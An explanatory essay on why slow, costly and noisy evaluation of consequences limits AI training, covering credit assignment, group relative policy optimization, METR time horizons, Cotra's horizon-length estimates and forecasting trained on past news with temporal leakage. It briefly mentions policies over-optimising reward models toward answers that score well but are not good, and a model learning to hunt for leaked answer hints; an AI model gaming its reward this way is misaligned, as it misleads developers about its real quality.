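# Learning from delayed and costly evaluations of consequences in AI training

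## What makes the consequences of a decision slow or costly to evaluate

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving scores. It works best where scores come quickly and cheaply, as in games, programming and mathematics problems with known answers. Many decisions that people would like to hand to AI systems are slow or expensive to score. A firm learns whether its prices were right only after customers renew or leave, and a government learns whether a reading programme worked only after paying for a study that follows children for years.

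Researchers disagree about how much slow and expensive feedback holds AI back. Some expect it to limit AI systems in business, policy and research long after they excel at programming. Others expect the skills that models learn on quick tasks to carry over to slow ones, or to let AI reshape society before the limit matters. Both views depend on why consequences are hard to evaluate, and there are several quite different reasons.

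### How a score changes a model

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) set out the standard terms in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A program called the agent observes part of its environment and takes an action. The environment changes, and the agent may receive a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In a language model, the policy is the trained network, and an action may be a piece of text, a search or a command to a computer. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the start of the attempt to its score.

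Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode:

Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … 

Here r₀ is the reward after the first action, r₁ is the reward after the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. With γ at 0.99, a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. In many tasks every reward except the last is zero, so the agent gets no indication of how well it is doing until the episode ends. An accurate value function, which is a learned estimate of the total reward still to come from a given situation, lets the agent judge its position earlier.

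The update is the step in which scores change the policy, so a batch can't contribute to it until its scores exist. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to one programming problem and three of them pass the tests. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.375. The training algorithm adjusts the network to make the three passing solutions more likely, each with a weight of 0.625 (1 minus the average), and the five failures less likely, each with a weight of −0.375. If all eight had failed, every difference from the average would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the batch. Developers repeat this process over many problems. It is a simplified form of group relative policy optimization, which was used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

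### Scores from people and scores from programs

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for training on human ratings. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgments of its answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, they run reinforcement learning using the reward model's scores. People rate a limited set of answers, and the reward model scores as many more as training requires.

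The reward model is a proxy, a quick or cheap measurement that stands in for what the developers want. Lambert warns that training can over-optimise it, so that the policy drifts towards answers that score well but are not good. Slow consequences add another gap between the score and what the developers want, because a rater sees the answer but not its results. For example, a rater may find a business plan convincing and score it highly, but the business may still make less profit than expected.

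Automatic checks don't need a human rater. Typical examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), are exact matches with a known answer in mathematics and unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code on set inputs and compare the output with the correct one. These checks are attractive largely because they save time and money. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says a program returns the same score every time, "instantly and for nearly free".

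Even these scores are partial. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a correct program must pass the public tests, but a program that passes them may still be wrong, since the tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to check for. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes human ratings as noisy and automatic checks as cleaner, but notes that automatic checks may yield a positive score only rarely and measure a narrow part of what makes an answer good. Developers can still collect such scores in bulk and can find and fix a bad test in an afternoon, whereas a bad measure of a five-year outcome may go unnoticed for five years.

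### Delay, cost, noise and attribution

People often say that feedback is "slow" or "hard to get" when they mean one of four things. Each can occur without the others.

Feedback delay is the calendar time between a decision and the moment when someone can score its result. A forecaster who predicts in January who will win a November election has to wait until then to be scored, although looking up the result costs almost nothing. Luck plays some part in a close race, so an eclipse prediction isolates delay better. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse in 2045, there is only one calculation to judge, luck does not affect the result, and checking it will cost almost nothing, but nobody can observe the result before then.

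Evaluation cost is the money, labour or computation needed to score one result. A chemist choosing between compounds might get a precise answer the same afternoon from a laboratory assay, which tests how strongly a compound acts on its target. But if each assay costs several thousand dollars, the chemist cannot afford ten thousand of them. Measuring AI can also be expensive. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, had professionals attempt benchmark tasks to learn how long the tasks take people. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who works at METR, estimated that this cost at least tens of thousands of dollars for the main set of tasks, and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. He expected the method to become expensive for tasks that last weeks or months.

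Noise is the share of a result that comes from luck. A blackjack player deciding whether to draw another card has only one decision to evaluate and learns the outcome in seconds, for the price of a small bet. But good choices often lose. If one way of playing wins 52% of hands and another wins 50%, a hundred hands of each are too few to show which is better, because chance alone typically moves each percentage by about five points.

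Attribution is difficult when many decisions share one result. A chess program can finish a game against a fixed opponent in seconds, the rules determine who won, and chance plays no part. But if the program loses, it still has to work out which of its forty moves caused the loss. Researchers call this task credit assignment. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes a few choices in a row, where only the first determines whether it gets the reward. A training method that spread the credit evenly would also reinforce the later choices, which had no effect.

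These difficulties need different remedies. Money can buy more assays, or enough hands of blackjack to average out the luck, but it can't make an eclipse happen sooner. Running a thousand trials of a slow experiment in parallel reduces the noise, but the results still arrive just as late. The chess program already gets instant, free and exact scores, and needs a better way to connect them with its moves.

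Real problems tend to combine several of these difficulties. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe how hard it is to recommend podcasts at Spotify when the aim is a listening habit that still holds sixty days later. The outcome is late and very noisy, because people's listening varies for many reasons and one recommendation is a tiny part of two months' experience. If a listener becomes devoted to a show, the credit might belong to the recommendation that introduced it, to later reminders, or to a playlist that came before either. Maystre and colleagues add that the first recommendation may be valuable only if later ones bring the show up again, so its value depends on decisions the system has not yet made.

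Spotify's app already records the behaviour of hundreds of millions of listeners, so the cost per evaluation is a minor problem. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining choice as one between waiting several weeks for the full reward, which slows learning, and using short-term measures that reflect the long-term goal imperfectly.

### A one-year plan for a small firm

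A small firm has the same difficulties, with fewer decisions to learn from. Suppose an AI agent does the planning for a dozen-person company that services heating systems on annual contracts. Each January the agent reads the accounts and proposes prices, hires and a marketing budget, and the owner carries out the plan. The reward is the year's profit, as shown in the accounts at the end of December.

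Judging a model's business plan by a firm's profit after a year delays feedback by that year and costs whatever it takes to run a real firm on a plan that may be bad, with wages and customers at stake. A mild winter or the collapse of a rival can affect the profit more than the plan does. The profit also reflects every price, every hire and whatever the owner changed during the year. Even with eight identical firms, each trying a different plan, the developers would get one batch of eight scores a year, while a model trained on programming can collect eight scores in minutes.

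### Task length, episode length and feedback delay

The time it takes to write the plan is separate from the time it takes to score it. Task length is how long a skilled human needs for the task, and a consultant might spend a week on the plan. Episode length is the number of steps in one attempt. The agent might make two hundred searches, calculations and edits, and finish within the hour. Feedback delay is the wait between finishing the plan and scoring it, which here is a year. A faster model shortens the hour but not the year, because the score depends on when customers' renewals are due.

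The quantities can vary independently, as some rough, invented figures show.

| Task | Task length for a human | Episode length | Feedback delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a software bug that tests can check | 2 hours | Dozens of steps | Seconds |
| Write a long proof for a proof-checking program | Months | Thousands of steps | Minutes |
| Word one letter asking a customer to renew | 10 minutes | A few steps | Up to a year |
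| Write the heating firm's one-year plan | A week | About 200 steps | A year |

Simulation can widen the gap between the length of an episode and the calendar time needed to evaluate it. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) put language models in charge of buying for a simulated produce wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning the model can make up to 60 tool calls to query records or place orders, and a program then simulates the rest of the day. The model is graded only on how much the value of the business has changed by the end of the quarter. The episode is long, and a customer that receives less than it ordered may cut back its orders weeks later in simulated time, but the real wait for a grade is only as long as the models and the simulator take to run.

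These distinctions matter for interpreting the time horizon, a widely quoted measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it tests new systems, defines the horizon as the task length at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace, not the time for which an AI can work independently. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks that they complete. The horizon has grown exponentially for years, but a horizon of several weeks would not show that an agent has learned to handle consequences several weeks away.

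The choice of tasks matters even more. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designs them to be self-contained and checkable by a program. Rein gave ease of checking as one reason for working in those fields. Each task can be scored soon after the work ends, however long a human would need to do it. A model can therefore double its time horizon without ever dealing with a delayed result. METR also notes that any task a program can grade can be used for training, and that developers train heavily on such tasks, which makes it hard to build gradable tests that do not overestimate real-world performance.

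A longer horizon still has some value for the heating firm, because an agent that can carry out a complicated piece of work, revising as problems appear, will probably write a more coherent plan than one that loses track after ten minutes. But it may not be able to tell which coherent plans will make money, and the early evidence from simulation is discouraging. Of the 16 frontier models that Bansal and colleagues tested, only 3 earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule. They also studied nine models more closely, over 323 simulated quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries by ordering less. In 69 of those quarters, the models wrote that the falling orders were linked to their own short deliveries, and in 12 they also extended protection against shortfalls to every customer within three days.

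That is one simulated trade, and the count of 12 leaves out models that had protected their customers from the start. Part of the failure also had little to do with delay. When a model had written down a forecast of demand, it usually stocked less than 60% of that amount, so it failed to act on what it had already worked out.

### Ways of coping

Developers can train a model to make good decisions with slow consequences without waiting for every result. They can train on past records, such as other heating firms' plans and accounts from years that have already ended. They can reward a proxy, such as the number of customers who have renewed by March. With selective evaluation, they reserve the full, expensive measurement for the few plans they would learn most from. They can simulate the year in minutes, though the simulation may contain errors. Experts or other models can judge the decision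 by reading the plan and its reasoning, then revise their judgment when the accounts arrive. Developers can also train only on quick tasks and rely on carry-over, hoping that a model that has become good at programming and mathematics will also be good at planning a firm's year.

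## How delay, cost and noise limit learning

A developer with more money could give the heating firm's planning agent more than eight firms to learn from. Suppose that 10,000 similar firms each try a different plan every year. Each December the developer updates the model using that year's 10,000 scores, and in January the firms start on new plans. After five years the developer has 50,000 scores but has revised the model only five times, and no firm has yet tried a plan from the fifth revision. If a batch of programming problems takes ten minutes to run and score, a developer can fit more than 250,000 rounds into the same five years.

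### Samples and rounds

A sample is one scored attempt. A round is one cycle in which the model acts, receives its scores and is updated. Running trials in parallel gives a developer more samples but no more rounds.

How much this matters depends on the problem. Suppose a plan consists of twenty yes-or-no choices, such as whether to raise prices or hire another engineer. There are 1,048,576 possible plans, and 10,000 firms can try fewer than 1% of them. If each choice changes profit by a fixed amount regardless of the others, one round is enough to estimate all twenty amounts. But a price rise may increase profit only for firms that also hired the engineer and dropped an unpopular contract. In that case, the developer needs the first year's results to know which combinations to try in the second year.

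Reinforcement learning also needs many rounds because the scores describe plans that the current model wrote. Scoring four times as many plans halves the random error in the estimate of how the model should change. But if the developer then changes the model a lot at once, it will write plans unlike any that the firms tried, and the old scores will be a poor guide to how well those plans will do.

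Staggering the trials makes updates more frequent but doesn't shorten the wait for each trial's results. If a new group of firms starts every month, results arrive monthly after the first year, and the developer can make 49 updates in five years. But each update relies on plans that the model wrote a year earlier, so the longest chain in which each plan builds on the results of the one before is still only five plans long.

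### What theory says about delay

Researchers have studied delay most exactly in online learning, where a program makes decisions one after another and improves as it goes. They measure its performance by regret, the gap between what it earned and what the best single choice would have earned:

Rₙ = (total reward of the best fixed choice over n decisions) − (total reward the learner received)

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that late results increase regret by an amount that depends on how the outcomes arise. A typical case is a website that must choose advertisements for new visitors before it knows whether earlier visitors clicked.

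In a stochastic problem, each choice has its own fixed odds, like a set of biased coins, and luck on one decision has no bearing on the next. Here the penalty for delay is additive:

expected regret ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ Gᵢ

Δᵢ is the average loss from making choice i instead of the best one, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of times choice i is awaiting a result at once. Suppose a site chooses between two advertisements, one of which earns 0.1 less per visitor, and every result arrives 99 visitors late. The delay then adds at most about 10 to the regret, whether the site serves a thousand visitors or a million.

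In an adversarial problem, the learner can assume nothing about the outcomes, and they may even come in the order that is worst for it. Joulani and colleagues handle this by running several copies of an ordinary learner. A copy that has made a decision waits for the result before it makes another, and the program creates a new copy whenever all the others are waiting. With a delay of 99 decisions it ends up with 100 copies, and each of them learns from only a hundredth of the decisions. The penalty is multiplicative. If f(n) is the guaranteed limit on regret without delay and G is the largest number of results outstanding, the new limit is

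(G + 1) × f(n / (G + 1))

For many learners, f(n) grows roughly as the square root of n. Over 10,000 decisions, the limit would be about 100 without delay and 100 × √100, or 1,000, with 99 results outstanding.

These are upper limits, so the true effect of delay could be smaller. Joulani and colleagues believe the contrast between adding and multiplying is real, but they had matching lower limits only for problems where the learner also sees what its rejected choices would have earned.

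The additive result is encouraging for a service that makes a steady stream of similar decisions under stable conditions. It is much less encouraging for the heating firm, because the theory measures delay in decisions, not years. A firm that writes one plan each January has each year's accounts before it writes the next plan, so the penalty for delay is zero, but it still needs thirty years to learn from thirty plans. The theory also compares the learner with one fixed choice from a known list, whereas a firm's plan changes the customers, staff and cash it has at the start of the following year.

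### How many trials it takes to see a difference

Noise makes a shortage of samples worse. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two models more often produces a plan that succeeds. A standard formula gives the number of trials needed in each group, or arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of detecting a difference that does not exist at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. For success rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 trials per arm.

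The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so detecting a small improvement takes many trials. Telling 5% from 6% takes more than 8,000 trials per arm. Comparing two ways of playing blackjack that win 50% and 52% of hands takes about 9,800 hands each. A computer can play that many hands in moments, but few developers could find 9,800 heating firms for a trial.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in the largest trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They tested whether language models help people with almost no laboratory experience do hands-on biology. They randomly assigned 153 novices either to a group of 77 that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, or to a group of 76 that could use only the internet. The participants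 worked independently for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is only weak evidence that the models were no help, because the tasks were much harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and detecting a difference that large takes only about 75 people per arm, even at 90% power. By the formula above, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 per arm. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

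Finer measurements provided more information from the same participants. Those with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with models as without. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit is likely but a small harm is still possible.

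A larger trial would have reduced the noise but taken more laboratory time. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, which comes to more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory for one comparison. Adding participants would not have made the results more current. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the trial, and by the time of publication Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep changing.

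### Effective horizon length

Delay also affects forecasts of how much computation it will take to train powerful AI. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated this for a transformative model, meaning one with an impact at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution. Her estimate depended heavily on what she called the effective horizon length. As quoted in the AI Futures Project's later essay *Beyond The Last Horizon*, she defined this as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse.

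Her formula multiplies three quantities:

training computation = F × H × KP^α

The total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, is the product of F, H and KP^α. F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes the model to process as much as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. KP^α is the number of samples, where P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network, and K and α are constants estimated from experiments.

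With 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second and 10¹⁴ samples, training with a one-minute horizon takes about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. A one-year horizon is 525,600 times as long, so it takes about 3 × 10³⁷. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon her "biggest source of uncertainty". She thought that models trained on short horizons could do a good deal of valuable work, such as customer service and routine programming. A transformative model might still need long horizons, because it might need mental abilities that evolution shaped over generations lasting many years.

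She therefore split the estimate into three cases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, lists them in *grokking bioanchors*, its guide to her report:

| Case | Effective horizon in subjective time | Central estimate | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |

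The remaining 35% went to other ways of estimating the total and to the possibility that all of them were too low.

A model that runs fast can go through a long period of subjective time in much less calendar time. In a footnote, Cotra says that the long case would probably require the model to run thousands of steps per second, since training would otherwise take too much calendar time. That works if the model's surroundings can run as fast as the model, which is possible in a simulation but not in a real firm.

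### Objections to the horizon estimate

Cotra's formula has uncertain inputs, and small changes in them have large effects. One of these inputs is the exponent α. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, favours a value of 1, on theoretical grounds and because the most careful large experiment on language found that value, but other experiments have found very different values. For a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, Cotra's central estimate, raising α from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the number of samples by about 800.

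The horizon is just as hard to determine. A person learning to run a company gets useful feedback, such as a customer's reaction or a missed delivery, much sooner than the months or years that the task's feedback loop seems to take. Putting "one year" into the formula therefore probably overstates the computation, but nobody knows how to divide such a task into its shorter loops or how much each contributes.

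Developers can also do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones. Cotra allowed for this possibility, and a rough calculation made after her report tried to put a number on it. The calculation starts from a long task whose horizon is ten million times that of a short one, so that training on it from scratch costs ten million times as much. It borrows a formula that researchers had fitted to models that learned from ordinary text and then moved on to computer code. According to that formula, a larger model carries over more from its early training and needs fewer samples of the new task. If the developer makes the model c times larger, the cost relative to training on the short task alone is

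c^1.8 + 7.74 × 10¹¹ × c^−2.1

The first term is the cost of training the larger model on short tasks, and the second is the cost of the long samples it still needs. Their sum is lowest when the model is about 1,163 times larger, where it comes to about 600,000, compared with a penalty of ten million without transfer.

Even that saving looks doubtful. A model 1,163 times larger also takes about 1,163 times as much compute to run on each long sample, which is missing from the second term. Including it eliminates the saving. The borrowed formula also may not apply to networks this large or to skills far from programming. The calculation is therefore poor evidence either way, and experiments with trained models provide better evidence on transfer.

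### Why longer tasks have not visibly slowed progress

METR's measurements show no slowdown in progress as developers moved from short answers to tasks that take people hours, even though a slowdown would be expected if longer horizons made training much more expensive. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes and found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR's revised estimates of January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, with horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

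The newest figures are the least certain. A correction to METR's method in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its figures can therefore show that horizons grew very quickly up to early 2026, but not whether growth has sped up or slowed down since.

There is a good argument that it ought to slow down. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared how much information models get from two kinds of training in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pre-training, a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Every token gives it something to learn from: up to about 16 bits of information at first, and perhaps 3 bits once it has become good at predicting. In reinforcement learning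 on a task that it can only pass or fail, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single score. If it passes with probability p, that score carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result provides at most 1 bit of information, which happens when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 5%, it provides about 0.29 bits. An attempt that takes 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, and one that takes a million tokens yields at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that the move to reinforcement learning has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000, and that longer tasks will cut it further. He cites the writer Steve Newman, who pointed out that a model practising on month-long projects might get only one bit a month to learn from.

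Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Developers can raise the limit by awarding marks for partial success. Some bits are also more useful than others, since whether a program works matters more than the exact wording of a stranger's forum comment. He guesses that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the particular things they practise but adds less to their general ability than pre-training did.

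*Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* offers several answers to its title question, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had put to the public. Its author, Goedecke, suggests that AI companies may be getting far more out of the same chips, often by fixing mistakes. He repeats a story that an early training run for GPT-4 added up many small numbers in a format that was too imprecise. Models may also have improved in ways that need little extra computation, such as keeping track of more material or being less likely to give up. He cites a well-known experiment in which models appeared to fail at long puzzles, but by his account they did not attempt the puzzles after seeing that they would take hundreds of steps.

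Goedecke also suggests that people are bad at judging models' progress once the models are about as capable as the people judging them. That may explain some public impressions, but it does little to explain METR's results, which depend on whether models complete set tasks.

Effective compute, which is computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, also grew faster each year than Cotra had forecast, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Reinforcement learning also started from a very small base. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, a developer can do ten times as much of it and raise the total cost by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

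Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* gives a more general reason for caution about smooth trends. A steady trend is usually the sum of many separate advances, each of which may have looked like a breakthrough to the people who made it, and without them progress would have slowed. So Ord could be right about the rising cost of long tasks even though the trend has held, if other improvements have so far offset that cost. AI companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much each improvement contributed. If the small-base explanation is right, progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, showed no sign of a slowdown.

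All of this evidence is about the computation each episode needs, not the wait for a result. More chips, better code and larger budgets can make long episodes cheaper or faster, but they do not make a customer decide sooner whether to renew. METR's trend is therefore only weak evidence about how well AI will learn from results that take a year to arrive.

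## Learning from outcomes that are already known

The heating firm's owner must wait until December to see how this year's plan turns out, but another firm's accounts for 2023 are already available. In what forecasters call backtesting, a developer could show a model only what that firm knew in January 2023, ask it what would happen that year, and immediately score its answer against the accounts.

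Backtesting is harder with language models because their training text may include the outcome. Developers therefore look for events that happened after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. For example, a model whose text ends in mid-2024 can be tested on the US election of November 2024.

### How Future-as-Label works

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) turns backtesting into a training method called Foresight Learning. The method uses only news articles published up to a chosen past date to generate a yes-or-no question about something that should become clear later.

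The predictor, the model being trained, is Qwen3-32B. It receives the question and articles published before the chosen date, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a probability. A separate model, the resolver, reads later news and determines whether the event happened. The resolver doesn't change during training and never sees the forecasts, so the predictor can't raise its score by arguing more persuasively.

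The reward is the log score:

reward = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best possible reward is zero, and confident mistakes cost the most. The predictor makes four attempts at each question, and training compares each reward with the group's average, as with the eight programming solutions earlier. Suppose the four forecasts are 20%, 50%, 60% and 90%:

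| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Minus the average | Reward if it does not | Minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.61 | −0.88 | −0.22 | +0.81 |
| 50% | −0.69 | +0.04 | −0.69 | +0.34 |
| 60% | −0.51 | +0.22 | −0.92 | +0.12 |
| 90% | −0.11 | +0.62 | −2.30 | −1.27 |

If an event happens, training favours the reasoning behind a 90% forecast, even if the forecast was only lucky. But over many questions, honest probabilities score best. For events that happen 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average, a forecast of 90% scores −0.76, and a forecast of 50% scores −0.69.

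The full version of group relative policy optimization also divides each difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues leave out this division, and *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why it does harm. Suppose the rewards vary twice as much when an event fails to happen as when it happens. Dividing by the spread then halves the weight of the failures, so training pushes the model's forecast for an event with a true chance of 70% towards 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.15), or about 82%. In the paper's experiments, the division made models overconfident but hardly changed how often their favoured answer was right.

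### How well it works

Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025 and horizons from days to several weeks. One test used 293 later questions that people had written for Metaculus, a public forecasting site. On these questions, training lowered the model's Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, from 0.247 to 0.179. It also lowered calibration error, the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred, from 0.218 to 0.104. An untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters had a Brier score of 0.211.

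The untrained model was a weak starting point, since answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. Some of the improvement may have come simply from learning how often such events happen. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, tested this possibility with questions generated from the risks that listed US companies disclose in their reports, such as whether a firm would announce a share buyback within eight months or so. The untrained model scored 0.238 and the trained one 0.198, slightly ahead of GPT-5 at 0.199. Always giving the average rate from the training data scored 0.224, so learning that rate alone could account for about a third of the improvement.

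The trained model forecast legal and operational events best. On 68 questions about revenue and sales, it did slightly worse than the untrained model, scoring 0.253 against 0.248 (lower is better). The sample is small, but sales are what the heating firm's owner would most like to predict.

The whole team works for Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells data produced in this way, so results from other groups matter. Several have also found that training on outcomes helps, although none of them repeated the Future-as-Label experiment exactly:

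- Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. Its forecasts became competitive with those of much larger models.
- Ye and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Amazon, trained a model on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Its Brier score on later events fell from 0.731 to 0.626, on a version of the scale where evenly spread guesses score 0.771. When they trained the same model with Chandak's method, it did worse than the untrained model on one benchmark and better on another.
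- Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used more than 2,100 Polymarket questions and improved calibration by 30–40%.

Even so, the best model that Ye and colleagues trained remained less accurate than the market's prices. *ForecastGym* (2026) found the same for newer models that had not had this training, when it gave them only evidence it had collected before the results were known.

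### When later knowledge leaks into the past

Information from after the forecast date can leak to a model through the documents it reads or through its training. The model can then look up or remember an answer it was supposed to predict.

Search engines' date filters often let through information from after the cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 questions whose outcomes were already known. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, a page gave the answer outright. For example, a 2021 question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, and the search returned a 2016 article with a sidebar that mentioned a launch in December 2023. On 93 questions, a model scored 0.108 with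 the pages that leaked most and 0.242 with clean pages (lower is better). Its score with clean pages was no better than with no pages.

Better filters help, and *OracleProto* (2026) reports that only 1.37% of 10,000 sampled search results still leaked after filtering. Saving pages before the outcome is known is safer, but someone has to start early enough. Turtel and colleagues relied on publishers' dates, but an article may have been edited after its listed date.

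Leakage through training is harder to detect. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that official knowledge cutoffs are unreliable and that only a model's release date firmly limits what its training data can include. In Future-as-Label, Turtel and colleagues say that all their training events came after Qwen3's cutoff, but Chandak and colleagues note that Qwen3 has no official cutoff. It was released in April 2025, so its original training data may have included many of the outcomes that Future-as-Label used for training and some that it used for testing. Qwen3's poor score before the Future-as-Label training suggests that it had retained little of this information, but the training could have taught it to use what it had retained.

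Faint memories can matter a great deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as something that moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the truth:

Brier score with leakage = (1 − w)² × Brier score without leakage

Suppose a forecast made without leaked information gives 40% to an event that then happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. This false improvement is three quarters as large as the one from full leakage, which would move the forecast to 100% and the score to 0.

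Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found that this check can raise false alarms. Four of the five leading models they tested did better on older questions, even though every question had resolved after the models' cutoffs, because models have more information about the period just before their training text ends. A better check is to look for a sudden jump in accuracy at the cutoff, or to compare the model with an earlier one that could not have seen the outcomes.

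Leakage can also spoil the training. When Chandak and colleagues left hints of the answers in their questions, training made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for hints. Paleka and colleagues point out that training a model on who won an election also gives it information about earlier events, such as who won the primaries. Training in date order prevents this, but the model then only practises predicting a short way ahead. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order.

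The longer a plan takes to play out, the fewer known outcomes there are that a model hasn't already seen in its training text. To practise on a one-year plan without leakage, a model needs training text that ends before the plan begins, so the text must be at least a year old. For a policy whose effects take five years, a developer in October 2026 would need a model trained only on text from before October 2021. The developer could train such a model, but it would lack five years of information that might help it make decisions today.

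### Which questions survive, and how many are independent

Backtests also leave out questions that have not yet resolved, which can reveal the answers to the questions they include. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" If a researcher includes it in a 2025 backtest because the answer is known, a forecaster can infer that the answer is no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one earlier dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way.

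Failed companies cause a similar problem. Newspapers write less about a company after it closes, so few questions written from later news concern the revenue it would have had. Heating firms that go bankrupt stop producing accounts, and a model trained on the surviving firms could learn that risky plans usually work. Turtel and colleagues avoid some of this hindsight by writing questions from earlier articles. But they also discard questions that the resolver cannot answer with high confidence, which favours events that the press reported clearly.

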